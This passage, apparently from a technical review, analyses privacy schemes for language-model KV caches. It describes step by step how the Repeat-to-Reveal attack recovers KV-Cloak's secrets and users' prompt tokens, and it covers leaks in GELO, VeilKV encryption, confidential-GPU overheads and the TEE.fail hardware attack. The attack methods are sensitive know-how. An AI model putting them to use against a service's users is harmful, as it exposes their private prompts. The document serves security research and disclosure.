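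The service never has to undo this shuffle. RoPE has already encoded each token's position in its key, and attention adds up the contributions of all the tokens, so their storage order doesn't matter as long as keys and values get the same shuffle.

A shuffle has no effect, however, when all the rows are identical, as they can be if a prompt repeats one token. To deal with this case, Luo and colleagues added a secret matrix A:

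K′ = SP(K + A)M

A contains marker numbers much larger than anything in K. To set their size, Luo and colleagues ran the excerpt from "The Bitter Lesson" through the model, found the largest absolute value in the cache, θ, and chose markers between 3θ and 4θ.

The marker also lets the service read a block without storing P. Removing S and M leaves PK + PA. The service can then work out PA from the positions of the unusually large numbers and subtract it. For example, suppose a block contains the values 5, 10 and 11, and the marker adds 40 to the first. Shuffling might then give 10, 45 and 11. The service identifies 45 as the marked value, subtracts 40, and continues with 10, 5 and 11.

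Yi and colleagues report that the marker occupies a single row in the released code. The code creates S, M and the marker once and reuses them for all later blocks, so only P changes.

### Folding the secret into the weights

Multiplying by M takes the most work, so KV-Cloak does this in advance by changing the model's weights. Luo and colleagues use one matrix, M₁, for keys and another, M₂, for values. The value weights become W_v M₂, and the weights that process the attention output absorb the inverse of M₂, so the two cancel. For keys, the query weights absorb the inverse of M₁, which leaves the attention scores unchanged:

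q(M₁⁻¹)ᵀ(kM₁)ᵀ = qkᵀ

RoPE complicates this for keys, because its rotation R_i comes between the weights and M₁:

k_i M₁ = x_i W_k R_i M₁

KV-Cloak can combine M₁ with W_k in advance only if M₁ commutes with the RoPE rotation R_i at every position i, meaning R_i M₁ = M₁R_i. Luo and colleagues proved that M₁ can then only rotate and scale the coordinate pairs that RoPE rotates, without mixing different pairs. Rotating a pair by 30 degrees and then by 50 gives the same result as rotating it by 50 and then by 30, but matrix multiplication generally depends on the order.

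This requirement greatly reduces the number of secret parameters. The 128 coordinates form 64 pairs, so if M₁ only rotates each pair, it has 64 secret angles. An unrestricted orthogonal matrix of the same size would have 8,128 free parameters.

The changed weights also have to stay secret, because anyone with both W_k and W_k M₁ could solve for M₁. Belikov and Fedotov found the same problem in KV-Shield. Luo and colleagues calculate that the secret matrices for Llama-3.1-8B take up 898 KB and would fit easily in a TEE. But the attention weights that contain the folded secrets take up about 2.7 GB at 16 bits per number. A service would also have to protect the GPU that uses these weights.

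### Accuracy, speed and resistance to the three attacks

Luo and colleagues ran the inversion, collision and injection attacks on caches from six models with KV-Cloak turned on. All the attacks failed, even Collision+. The highest BERTScore for any attack, model or layer was 0.113 and the highest ROUGE-L was 0.068, both about what random text would get.

KV-Cloak didn't noticeably change the models' accuracy. Every MMLU score was the same to three decimal places, and SQuAD scores rose by at most 0.006, probably because of rounding differences. Luo and colleagues tested this by protecting the cache after prefill and restoring it for decode, as a service would when sending it between machines.

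In Luo and colleagues' tests, KV-Cloak took 15.41 milliseconds per gigabyte to protect and restore Llama-3.1-8B's cache in blocks of 16 tokens, or about 20 milliseconds for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. This added 0.45% to the prefill time. Adding noise took 4.88 milliseconds per gigabyte, while AES encryption was far slower. The tests used a plain PyTorch program without specialized GPU code. Luo and colleagues consider it feasible to build KV-Cloak into vLLM but hadn't done so, and their version doesn't support caches stored as 8-bit or 4-bit integers.

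The timing and accuracy results are convincing for the models tested, but the security tests are much weaker evidence. Luo and colleagues tested only their own attacks, which either compare a stolen cache with caches from the unmodified model or load the stolen cache into that model. Any secret mixing of the rows and columns should defeat these attacks. The simple scheme K′ = SKM would probably have passed the same tests, even though they had already explained how to break it. None of the attacks, including Collision+, is designed to solve for S, M or A.

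### The argument from b! permutations

The argument that KV-Cloak would withstand an attacker who does try to recover the secrets is therefore theoretical. A block of b tokens has b! possible orders. Luo and colleagues estimate that the attacker would need on the order of (b²d + bd²) × b! operations and conclude that this is infeasible for blocks of 16, 32 or 64 tokens.

Their formula doesn't clearly support this for the usual block size of 16 tokens. Sixteen tokens can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, which gives roughly 6 × 10^18 operations. Ignoring constant factors, a GPU that performs 50 trillion operations per second would finish in about a day and a half. With 32 tokens, the estimate rises to about 10^41 operations, which is far too many to be feasible.

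A larger block helps only if the attacker has to try the orders one by one. Thomas and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can sometimes ignore a shuffle by comparing a property that shuffling doesn't change. Belikov and Fedotov discuss a similar leak in their scheme, GELO, in which a TEE multiplies each batch of hidden states H by a fresh secret matrix G before an untrusted GPU processes it. If G is orthogonal, (GH)ᵀ(GH) = HᵀH, so the GPU's operator can learn, without knowing G, how the coordinates of the hidden states vary together. To hide this, Belikov and Fedotov suggest using a non-orthogonal matrix or adding random vectors to the batch.

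The same algebra applies to KV-Cloak, because Luo and colleagues used orthogonal matrices for S:

K′ᵀK′ = Mᵀ(K + A)ᵀ(K + A)M

Neither S nor P appears on the right-hand side, so anyone with a protected block can calculate a matrix that is the same for all b! orders. This doesn't directly reveal the text, since M and A still disguise it, but those are the parts KV-Cloak reuses from block to block. Luo and colleagues recognized that a long-running service would need to replace its secrets from time to time, and left an efficient way to do so for future work. In November 2026, Yi and colleagues exploited the reuse of M and A to break KV-Cloak.

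## How KV-Cloak was broken in November 2026

Yi and colleagues named their attack on KV-Cloak Repeat-to-Reveal. The attacker must be able to read protected cache blocks and submit prompts to the service. The attacker and victim must also share a secret configuration, meaning that KV-Cloak protects both users' blocks with the same S, M and marker. The attacker needs the public model, the tokenizer and the block size, but not the secrets, the victim's text, or the modified weights that contain M.

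An operator who can read a pool of offloaded caches and also has an ordinary user account could meet these conditions. The least certain condition is that the attacker and victim share the same secrets. KV-Cloak's released code reuses its secrets for every block, so all users of one running copy share them, but a second copy would have its own. Yi and colleagues assume that the attacker and victim use the same copy, and did not measure how often this would be true in a real service.

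Otherwise, the attack assumes no more than KV-Cloak's designers allowed an attacker. Luo and colleagues had relied on the b! possible orders of a block of b tokens to stop an attacker with the same access.

### Why one repeated token defeats the shuffle

If a prompt repeats one token, every row of a first-layer value block is the same, so shuffling the rows changes nothing. Luo and colleagues added the marker for this case, but in the released code it changes only one row. The other 15 rows of a normal block stay identical, so the shuffle can change only the marker's position.

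The toy model from earlier shows this for b = 3. The values of "cat", "sun" and "dog" are 5, 10 and 11. Leaving M aside for now, suppose the marker adds 30 to the first token's value. The prompt "cat sun dog" becomes (35, 10, 11), which can be arranged in six different orders. The prompt "cat cat cat" becomes (35, 5, 5), which can be arranged in only three. After the shuffle, KV-Cloak multiplies the block by the secret matrix S. Let S be one third of the matrix with rows (2, −1, 2), (2, 2, −1) and (−1, 2, 2).

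| Marker's position after the shuffle | Number of shuffles with this result | Block before mixing | Stored block |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | (35, 5, 5) | (25, 25, −5) |
| Second | 2 | (5, 35, 5) | (−5, 25, 25) |
| Third | 2 | (5, 5, 35) | (25, −5, 25) |

Yi and colleagues call the set of distinct stored blocks the orbit. For a repeated token, the orbit shrinks from b! blocks to b, where b is the number of tokens per block. With 16 tokens per block, about 21 trillion shuffles produce only 16 distinct blocks. The attacker doesn't need to know which shuffle KV-Cloak used, because about 1.3 trillion shuffles produce each block.

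The size of the orbit depends on the marker. If the marker changed two rows in different ways, a repeated token would give 240 states, and if it changed all 16 rows differently, the token would give the full 21 trillion. The published recovery method works only for a marker in a single row, so a marker that changed more rows would stop this version of the attack. But Yi and colleagues warn that a design isn't secure just because one attack fails on it.

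### Working out the secrets from the differences

The three stored blocks in the table all contain the same contribution from "cat", so subtracting one block from another removes it. The first minus the second is (30, 0, −30), which is the marker multiplied by the difference between two columns of S. KV-Cloak uses an orthogonal S, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles, so the difference between any two columns has length √2. The vector (30, 0, −30) has length 30√2, so the marker must be 30.

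The average of the three blocks is (15, 15, 15). This equals 5u from "cat" plus 10u from the marker, where u is the sum of the columns of S. The attacker knows the 5 and the 10, so they divide the average by 15 to get u = (1, 1, 1). Subtracting 5u from the first stored block leaves (20, 20, −10), and dividing by 30 gives (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), the first column of S. The other two blocks give the other two columns in the same way. The attacker now has every column of S but can't tell what order they go in.

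Now suppose the victim's prompt is "dog cat dog". The marker turns its values into (41, 5, 11), a new shuffle turns these into (11, 41, 5), and KV-Cloak stores (−3, 33, 27). The attacker undoes S and gets 11, 41 and 5. They don't know which row contains the marker, so they subtract 30 from each in turn:

- from the first, which gives −19, 41 and 5
- from the second, which gives 11, 11 and 5
- from the third, which gives 11, 41 and −25

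Only the second result consists entirely of values in the codebook, so the block must contain "dog" twice and "cat" once, in an unknown order. A block of 16 tokens takes 16 such attempts, whereas trying every order would take 21 trillion.

In a real cache, each row has 64 or 128 numbers, and the released code stores C = SP(VM + A), where V holds the values and A the marker. If s_i and s_j are columns of S and a is the marker's row, the difference between two states is

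C_i − C_j = (s_i − s_j)aᵀ

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of a. A standard matrix decomposition finds the direction of a up to sign, the sign is known to be positive, and the factor √2 again gives the length. Further algebra recovers the columns of S and the repeated token's value after M has transformed it. The attacker can calculate the untransformed value from the public weights.

That comparison is enough to find M because KV-Cloak's M only rotates pairs of coordinates. If a pair was (1, 0) before and is (0, 1) after, M rotated it by 90 degrees. KV-Cloak needs this restricted form for keys because of RoPE, but the code also uses it for values. Yi and colleagues note that one known vector could not determine a general orthogonal M.

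A general M would probably only have delayed the attacker. Once the attacker knows S and the marker, they can learn another value before and after M is applied from each block of a different repeated token. For a head with 128 numbers, 128 suitable tokens would determine any M, and a prompt of 2,048 tokens could hold a block of each. Yi and colleagues did not need this extension and did not test it.

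### How many blocks the attacker needs

The attacker has to see all b states, but can't choose where the shuffle puts the marker. The first block always shows a new state. When 15 of 16 states have appeared, each further block has only a 1 in 16 chance of showing the last one, which takes 16 more blocks on average. Adding up the average waits gives

16 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) ≈ 54.1 blocks

The attacker needs about 870 tokens to complete the set for one head, and somewhat more to complete it for all heads, because each head has its own secrets. They can collect the blocks from several shorter prompts, as long as each prompt repeats the same token and KV-Cloak hasn't changed its secrets.

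Yi and colleagues tested different prompt lengths against 100 sets of secrets, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has two key-value heads. No attempts succeeded with 512 tokens, 60 succeeded with 1,024, and all 100 succeeded with 2,048. Every attempt that collected all the states also recovered the secrets accurately, so collecting the states is the only real obstacle. The whole calibration took less than a second for Qwen once the model was loaded, and just under two seconds for a Llama model.

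Larger blocks would add little protection. A block of 64 tokens has about 10^89 possible orders, but by the same formula the attack would need an average of 304 blocks, or about 19,400 tokens. Many current models accept a prompt that long.

### What the attack recovered

Yi and colleagues ran the attack on KV-Cloak's official code with eleven models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and TinyLlama families. They tested every model with 16-token blocks, and the smallest Qwen model also with 8- and 32-token blocks, for a total of thirteen configurations. The paper's abstract lists only nine models and eleven configurations. The victims' texts were the 3,000 English WildChat prompts, which were between 32 and 767 tokens long.

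The attack recovered every token multiset. The paper reports that all 116,571,072 matches were correct, but this total counts each token once per head, for each of two separate shuffles and for every configuration. For Qwen2.5-0.5B with 16-token blocks, the prompts contained about 780,000 scored tokens. The score was perfect because the attacker solves equations whose answers are exact apart from rounding, and the first-layer values of different tokens were far enough apart for the lookup to work.

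The score covers only complete blocks. A 40-token prompt fills two blocks and leaves 8 tokens over, and Yi and colleagues did not test whether the attack can read those. This could matter for a short prompt that ends with a password.

Other settings of KV-Cloak did not stop the attack. It also recovered everything when M was folded into the model's weights and, with an adapted calculation, when an optional scaling step was turned on. The results were the same with five other sets of secrets on the two models tested.

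They also ran KV-Cloak with a live vLLM engine and again recovered all tokens, from 602 of the prompts. The engine version, 0.8.5, was already old, but a newer one would be unlikely to change the result because the weakness is in KV-Cloak's algebra. The live test mainly shows that the attack is not limited to caches prepared under laboratory conditions.

### The order of the words

The attacker knows the order of the blocks but not the order of the tokens within each one. Yi and colleagues rebuilt each block one token at a time from the recovered tokens, using the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B to select the 16 most probable partial sequences at every step. They then compared the results with the original 602 prompts, using sentence embeddings (vectors that summarize a text) to measure similarity in meaning.

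| How the attacker orders the tokens | Tokens in the right position | Prompts exactly right | Mean embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random within each block | 7.7% | 0 of 602 | 0.817 |
| Language model, each block alone | 11.7% | 0 of 602 | 0.927 |
| Language model, with the text recovered so far | 28.6% | 1 of 602 | 0.947 |

The attack therefore does not recover the exact text of a typical prompt. The score of 0.947 should be compared with the 0.817 for random order. This measure evidently depends more on which words a text contains than on their order, and it ignores everything after the first 256 tokens. An attacker would usually learn what a prompt was about but could easily mistake details that depend on word order, such as who owed money to whom.

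A stronger language model might do better, since the one in this test was very small. Yi and colleagues also tried two much larger GPT models, Sol and Luna. Sol reproduced 4 of the 602 prompts exactly and Luna none. But these models received all of a prompt's tokens in a single list, which is harder to order than 16 tokens at a time. They also often changed the tokens instead of only rearranging them. Nobody has tested a strong model on the separate blocks.

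An attacker could recover the order more directly from the keys, because RoPE encodes each token's position in its key. Repeat-to-Reveal doesn't currently work on keys, since a repeated token has a different key at every position. However, KV-Cloak has to shuffle a block's keys and values in the same way. Attackers who have decoded the values of their own prompts would therefore learn much about how the matching keys were shuffled, and could perhaps use this to find the keys' secrets too. The low share of correct positions is thus only weak evidence that the order is safe.

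### Finding a password in a list

Yi and colleagues tested whether the tokens alone can reveal a secret. They made up 100 requests, each containing a password, card number, Social Security number, medical record number, name or postal address. One request, for example, states a password and asks the service to update it. The attacker knew all the surrounding text and had a list of 100 candidates, one of which was correct. The attacker inserted each candidate into the request, split the result into tokens, and measured how well these matched the recovered multiset.

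The correct candidate scored highest in 95 cases and tied for highest with one other in the remaining five. Breaking ties at random gives an expected accuracy of 97.5%, compared with 1% for guessing. The ties occurred when two candidates consisted of the same tokens in a different order, as can happen with two numbers that have the same digits. Without the recovered tokens, the attacker did no better than chance, so the known text alone did not reveal the answer.

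This result would apply to an operator who wants to know which customer on a list a message was about, but it doesn't show that the attack can discover an unknown card number. An attacker without a list could still remove the known surrounding tokens and learn which tokens the secret contains, though not their order. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a four-digit code has at most 24 possible orders, while a 16-digit card number could have billions.

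### When the secrets change

The attacker's solution largely fails once KV-Cloak replaces its secrets. Yi and colleagues changed S, M and the marker, then applied the old solution to the same 602 prompts, which recovered 0.4% of the tokens. After a new calibration, the attack again recovered all of them.

Changing the secrets every hour or every day would therefore do little to stop the attack, because the attacker could submit another 2,048-token prompt after each change. The attacker could also copy the victims' blocks first and decode them after calibrating for the secrets used in that period. To prevent this, the secrets would have to differ between the attacker's requests and the victims'.

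Separate secrets for each customer would meet that condition, but customers could no longer reuse each other's blocks, even for a public system prompt, and a service that folds M into the model's weights would need separate attention weights for each customer. A service could keep M the same and change only S and the marker. In a test of this change, the old solution recovered 1.7% of the tokens.

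In the same test, Yi and colleagues checked whether the model could still continue correctly from a restored cache. A check passed if the most likely next token was the same as without protection and the scores of all tokens differed only slightly. Changing S and the marker made almost no difference to the results, which were poor both before and after. With 32-bit numbers, about 65% of the checks passed, and nearly all the failures involved blocks that mixed real tokens with padding. With BF16, a 16-bit format, only about 1% passed. Luo and colleagues had found no loss of accuracy on MMLU and SQuAD. Errors small enough to leave benchmark accuracy unchanged can still fail this test, but a service that pads its inputs or uses BF16 would have reason to check the code before relying on it.

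Using fresh secrets also leaves some information exposed. Yi and colleagues tested a variant that disguised blocks with secret rotations of the rows and columns and with row scaling. Without calibration, the attacker chose among 100 candidate texts for each block by comparing the eigenvalues of VVᵀ, which summarize how similar the block's value vectors are to one another. Rotations don't change these eigenvalues, no matter how often a service replaces the rotations. The attacker picked the right text for 43% of the Qwen blocks and 67% of the Llama blocks, compared with 1% for random guessing.

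Another limit of the attack is that its lookup works only in the first layer, but this gives little protection if the attacker has the whole cache. A service could keep the first layer in protected memory, but the repeated-token trick may also work in deeper layers, though Yi and colleagues make no claim about them. If a prompt is a single token repeated, attention averages identical values and returns the same value, so all positions stay identical in every layer. This does not hold for models that put a special start token before the prompt. An attacker who found the secrets of a deeper layer this way would still have to search for the text token by token.

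### The developers' confirmation

Yi and colleagues contacted KV-Cloak's developers through GitHub and by email. The developers turned on private vulnerability reporting and invited a detailed report, which Yi and colleagues submitted on November 3, 2026. On November 17, the developers confirmed the report and acknowledged the vulnerability.

Yi and colleagues had a reason to emphasize the weakness, since they propose their own encryption scheme, VeilKV, as a replacement. But KV-Cloak's developers agreed with the finding despite having the opposite interest, which makes it better supported than most results from a single new paper. Yi and colleagues don't describe a fix, and they name no service that was using KV-Cloak, so the number of people whose data was at risk may be very small.

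### The same symmetry in two other schemes

Yi and colleagues sent repeated tokens through two other public implementations. The first, from Thomas and colleagues, shuffles the order of the tokens. The prompt was a start token followed by copies of one other token. Only the start token's row could visibly move, so a block of b tokens again had exactly b states, for every block size from 4 to 32.

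The second was PermLLM, in which Zheng and colleagues shuffle both the tokens and the numbers in each vector. Its outputs all looked different until Yi and colleagues sorted the numbers within each row, which removes the second shuffle. They then again found only b arrangements.

These tests are evidence against measuring security by counting permutations, but they did not recover anyone's text. The finding adds little to the case against shuffling token order, because Thomas and colleagues had already reconstructed prompts despite the shuffling. In PermLLM, only the user who wrote the prompt sees the shuffled numbers, so in normal use no outsider could exploit the symmetry. Recovering text from the states would require a separate method for each scheme.

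Papers in this field often cite a large number of possibilities as evidence that a scheme is secure. *CENTAUR* (2024) puts the number of possible permutations at 768!, which has nearly 1,900 digits, and reports that two attempts to find the right one failed. That scheme shuffles the numbers within a vector, so a repeated token would not expose it in the same way, but sorting might, as it did for PermLLM.

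### GELO and mixing that changes every time

Repeat-to-Reveal works because KV-Cloak reuses S, M and the marker. Belikov and Fedotov designed GELO to avoid this by drawing a new secret matrix G for every batch of hidden states H. The untrusted GPU computes queries, keys and values from GH, and the TEE removes G from the results. If an attacker fills a batch with one token, all rows of GH are multiples of the same vector, so the attacker learns only the sum of each row of G. GELO never uses that G again.

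GELO further protects against repeated tokens by mixing tokens from several users and adding random tokens when it detects unusual token frequencies. It also keeps the first few layers and the last one inside the TEE. It is not a direct replacement for KV-Cloak because it protects data during computation, not in storage. Belikov and Fedotov leave its use with KV caches in engines such as vLLM to future work.

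They describe what GELO leaks and say they have no cryptographic proof of its security. If G is orthogonal, the GPU's operator learns both how the coordinates of the hidden states vary together and the eigenvalues of HHᵀ, the same kind of summary that identified blocks in Yi and colleagues' test. A service can hide both by using a non-orthogonal G or by adding random "shield" rows, about 5% of the batch.

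Shields only as long as the real vectors are too weak. In batches of at least 256 tokens, a standard method for separating mixed signals reconstructed 5% of the hidden states almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 or more. When the shields were ten times as long as the real vectors, the cutoff for the top 5% fell below 0.28.

Belikov and Fedotov also trained neural networks to attack GELO. One was meant to identify which texts had contributed to a batch. With embeddings from a Qwen model, it assigned the correct texts at least 26% of the total probability in every setting, compared with 6% by chance. For Llama 2, the share fell to 7% in one setting with strong shields.

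Another network, trained to recover individual hidden states, did hardly better than chance when the batch contained many texts or the shields were strong. But with four texts of 64 tokens each and moderate shields, it assigned 27% or 41% of the probability to the right states, depending on the training method. GELO may therefore protect users less when few people are using the server, because there are fewer requests to mix.

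An attacker may also know part of a batch, such as a public system prompt. An attacker who knew every row could calculate G. In the tests, knowing some of the rows mostly made it harder to recover the others, until the attacker knew more than about 90% of them. Belikov and Fedotov regard this as a strength of GELO. More likely, the attacks used the information badly, since an attacker can always ignore it.

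The mixing itself is fairly fast. In a test of the projection step, GELO added 20% to 33% to the time for batches of up to 4,096 tokens. A complete prototype with one trusted and three untrusted GPUs was much slower, processing 669 tokens per second compared with 3,679 for the unprotected model on one GPU. Belikov and Fedotov attribute most of the difference to unoptimized data transfer.

Fresh mixing preserves the set of all vectors that can be made by combining the rows of H, which is a possible weakness that they didn't test. Each row of GH is such a combination, and G is invertible, so the rows of GH generate the same set. A batch of 512 tokens spans at most 512 of the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama-2-7B hidden state, so most other vectors lie outside the set. An attacker with the model's weights could calculate the hidden state for a candidate token, check whether it lies in the set, and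 build up the text one token at a time, as in the collision attack. Shields would enlarge the set slightly without removing the real states from it, although strong shields and low-precision numbers might introduce enough rounding error to spoil the check.

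## Encryption and confidential hardware: measured cost and coverage

AES, the standard cipher for stored data and network traffic, turns a cache block into bytes that look random to anyone without the key, even if the prompt repeats a single token. It has no secret matrix that an attacker could solve for. The usual objection is that encryption takes too long, and a measurement by Luo and colleagues seems to support this.

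### Two slow prototypes

Luo and colleagues measured AES on Llama-3.1-8B at 3,020.9 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, or about 0.33 GB per second. Computing the same gigabyte during prefill took 3,438.5 milliseconds. At that speed, a service would gain little from storing encrypted caches, because it could recompute them from the prompt in about the same time. But the researchers used a serial PyTorch program without specialized GPU code and described the test as a worst case.

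Yi and colleagues got a similar rate with VeilKV, their own encryption scheme. They used the same model but stored the cache as 32-bit numbers, at 256 KiB per token, and encrypted it on the CPU with 16 threads. The table gives their median times in milliseconds per gigabyte, calculated from the midpoint of each range of prompt lengths.

| Prompt length | Cache size | Time to protect | Per gigabyte | Time to restore | Per gigabyte |
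|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32–63 tokens | about 12 MB | 103 ms | about 8,300 ms | 37 ms | about 3,000 ms |
| 512–767 tokens | about 168 MB | 555 ms | about 3,300 ms | 494 ms | about 2,900 ms |

The conversion is rough, since protection for the longest prompts could have taken between 2,800 and 4,100 milliseconds per gigabyte, depending on the typical length within the range. The times fit a fixed time of about 70 milliseconds for each protection plus about 2,900 milliseconds per gigabyte, so the high figure for short prompts comes mostly from the fixed time.

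Both groups therefore needed about three seconds per gigabyte, or roughly four seconds for the 1.3 GB cache of a 10,000-token prompt. This agreement is weak evidence about the speed of AES itself, since both groups timed prototypes. VeilKV's times also include copying the cache between the GPU and main memory and authenticating it in a separate step.

### What faster implementations achieve

NVIDIA's confidential GPUs encrypt everything that passes between the GPU and the virtual machine using it, which makes them a useful test of AES on bulk data. *The Serialized Bridge* reports 40.4 GB per second of encrypted traffic, counting both directions. The rate fell to 5.5 GB per second when the encryption library could not use the processor's AES instructions. Disabling only the widest versions of these instructions reduced the rate by 3.4%, so the cipher was not the main bottleneck even at 40.4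 GB per second.

| Implementation | Rate | Per gigabyte | 1.3 GB cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES prototype of Luo and colleagues | 0.33 GB/s | 3,021 ms | 4.0 s |
| VeilKV, protecting long prompts | about 0.30 GB/s | about 3,300 ms | about 4.3 s |
| Confidential virtual machine, no AES instructions | 5.5 GB/s | 182 ms | 0.24 s |
| Confidential virtual machine, AES instructions | 40.4 GB/s | 25 ms | 0.03 s |

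At 25 milliseconds per gigabyte, encryption would take about 0.7% of the prefill time that Luo and colleagues measured, not far from the 0.45% they report for KV-Cloak. Assuming 16-bit numbers, their prefill processed only about 2,200 tokens per second, and an engine five times as fast would raise encryption's share to about 3.6%. Reaching 40.4 GB per second probably took several parallel transfers, which occupy processor cores that a server may need for other work.

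Many data-center network cards and SSDs can take over the encryption, using built-in AES circuits designed to keep up with the link or the drive. A 400-gigabit network card at full speed sends a gigabyte in 20 milliseconds, and encrypting at the same rate would add very little to that. NVIDIA measured 9.6 GB per second over RDMA. At that rate, sending a gigabyte takes 104 milliseconds, about four times as long as encrypting it at 40.4 GB per second.

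These rate comparisons are enough to reject the general claim that AES is too slow for KV caches. The two prototypes show only that a simple implementation is too slow. The comparisons don't show how a busy serving engine would perform, especially if it encrypted many small blocks separately.

### How VeilKV protects a cache

VeilKV derives keys for each request, whereas KV-Cloak reuses its secrets. Requests can still share text that isn't private, because VeilKV divides each request's cache into a public prefix, such as a standard system prompt, and a private tail. The service stores the prefix once for all requests that its sharing policy covers. Each tail belongs to one request, and VeilKV ties it to an owner, a nonce (a number used only once) and a key version, which Yi and colleagues call an epoch.

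Protection and recovery work as follows:

1. A trusted component derives separate keys for encryption and authentication, along with a starting value for the cipher.
2. It encrypts the cache bytes with AES-128 in counter mode.
3. It computes an authentication tag from the encrypted bytes and a description of the block, which includes the model, layer, position, number format, owner and epoch, as well as the previous block's tag.
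4. When a request needs the block, the component checks the description and the tag. It decrypts the block only if both are correct.

Each tag depends on the one before it, so the check fails if someone with write access to the store swaps two blocks or attaches a private tail to the wrong prefix. Checking the owner also addresses the kind of mistake Ibrahim and colleagues found in llama.cpp, where the server restored one user's conversation for another.

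Counter mode encrypts data by XORing it with a stream of pseudorandom bits. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. A new nonce gives each encryption a different stream. If the service used the same stream twice, XORing the two ciphertexts would cancel it out and leave the XOR of the two plaintexts.

In the toy model from earlier, "sun" has the value 10, or 1010 in binary, and "cat" has the value 5, or 0101. With the stream 0110, the service stores 1100 for "sun" and 0011 for "cat". An attacker who combines the two stored values gets 1111, the same result as combining 1010 and 0101. If the attacker wrote "sun", they can work out that the other user wrote "cat". VeilKV therefore records each request's nonce in a database and rejects it if it appears again, even after a restart.

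Yi and colleagues made 493,640 attempts to misuse protected data by changing its description, altering its bytes or cutting it short. VeilKV rejected all of them before any data reached the model. It also restored every byte exactly in 48,160 tests of legitimate use. In vLLM, the six tokens the model generated after each restoration matched those of an unprotected engine.

These tests show that the prototype works as intended, but they can't prove that it is secure. The better reason for confidence is that VeilKV uses AES and standard methods for deriving keys and authenticating data, which cryptographers have studied for decades, whereas KV-Cloak used new algebra.

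The service still has to trust the component that holds the keys. The prototype uses software in place of the hardware that would release keys only to that component. Yi and colleagues also assume that nobody can replace the nonce database with an older copy, because doing so could cause the service to use a nonce twice. The GPU needs the decrypted cache to compute attention, so an operator who can read GPU memory can bypass the encryption. Encryption also does not hide the amount of stored data, which roughly reveals the length of the prompt.

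### What confidential GPUs encrypt

GPU confidential computing aims to protect the cache while the model is using it. In the setup that *The Serialized Bridge* examines, Intel's TDX shields a virtual machine's private memory from the host operator, and NVIDIA's hardware shields a region of GPU memory from the host. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so data passes between the virtual machine and the GPU through shared buffers, encrypted and authenticated.

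The data in GPU memory, including the keys and values, is not encrypted, so computation runs at nearly full speed. A hardware firewall blocks access from outside. On a B300, a data-center GPU of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its usual speed with the protection on, and a memory test ran at 91%. A single program's transfers to the GPU slowed much more, from 55.5 to 11.3 GB per second.

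The effect on a service depends on how often it moves data between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Test on a B300 | Protection off | Protection on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a cache, time to first token | 405 ms | 935 ms | +131% |
| Decoding with Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | −13% |
| The same model, another configuration | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s | −22% |
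| Decoding with Gemma-4-26B, a mixture-of-experts model | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | −28% |
| GPT-OSS-120B at a low, fixed request rate | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | −1% |

The main cause of the slowdown is that encrypted transfers within a program have to wait for one another. GPUs normally carry out many copies at once while they compute, and serving engines rely on this. With encryption on, 16 parallel streams of small copies were no faster than one. Each copy also takes about 330 microseconds to set up, however little data it contains.

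vLLM makes six small copies to the GPU at each decoding step. In a profiled run, the average time for such a copy rose from 32 to 1,389 microseconds, which added about 8 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 21.5. When the engine restores a cache, a transfer of about 1.1 GiB has to share the same channel with these small copies.

Much of the loss was avoidable. Turning off vLLM's asynchronous scheduling, which is meant to overlap copies with other work, shortened the restore test from 935 to 413 milliseconds. In the dense-model test with the 22% loss, the same change raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, which recovered 57% of the lost throughput.

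The restore result looks suspiciously good. Moving 1.1 GiB at 11.3 instead of 55.5 GB per second should take about 84 milliseconds longer, but the measured difference from an unprotected GPU was only 8 milliseconds. The B300 results come from single runs, which could easily have missed a small remaining slowdown. The researchers work at Phala Network, a confidential-computing company with an interest in showing that the slowdown is fixable. The large effects are more credible because the researchers found the same transfer limits on two other GPU models.

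Moving less data also helps. On a smaller Blackwell GPU, the researchers configured vLLM to offload only blocks that had appeared at least twice. This reduced the data copied out of the GPU from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB and the time to first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds. It would also improve privacy, because a block that never leaves the GPU has no copy elsewhere to protect.

### Where the protection ends

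If the engine offloads a cache to the virtual machine's private memory, the GPU encrypts the data for the transfer and TDX protects it afterwards. If the cache goes to an outside disk or storage bucket, the service needs its own encryption, such as LMCache's, and has to keep the key inside the protected virtual machine.

*Here is a GIFT* (2026) presents a design for services whose serving engine is untrusted. A separate monitor tracks which user owns each block. If the engine moved blocks to its own main memory, the monitor would have to encrypt them first, which, according to the paper, would add too much overhead. The monitor instead reserves protected memory that the engine can't read and lets the engine request transfers to and from it. This avoids the encryption overhead only while the reserved memory has room.

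On the B300, several GPUs can belong to one confidential virtual machine. With encryption on, they exchanged data at 510 GB per second over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. But the host operator runs the software that sets up the routes between GPUs, and the customer can't verify that software or its routing tables. NVLink encryption should limit what misdirected traffic reveals, though the researchers did not test this.

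They also left out transfers between machines. NIXL reads another GPU's memory directly, which conflicts with a design that hides GPU memory from everything outside. A confidential service that runs prefill and decode on separate machines would presumably have to send the cache through both virtual machines and encrypt it in between. Each cache would then cross the slow connection between a GPU and its virtual machine twice.

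### Attacks on the hardware

Customers rely on attestation, a signed report from the hardware that identifies the machine and the software it is running. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that requires opening a server and attaching a probe between the processor and its DDR5 memory. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. The researchers used this repetition to extract the keys that sign attestation reports, and showed that forged reports also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

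TEE.fail could expose KV caches, although it did not target them. An operator with a stolen signing key could pass off an ordinary machine as a protected one and then read everything on it, including the cache. The attack requires physical access, and Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks. Outside intruders rarely have that access, but a cloud company's staff may. Confidential hardware therefore protects better against a curious administrator than against an operator willing and equipped to attack the machine physically.

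Probing the GPU's unencrypted memory would be harder. On data-center GPUs like the B300, the memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, so the connections between them are difficult to reach.

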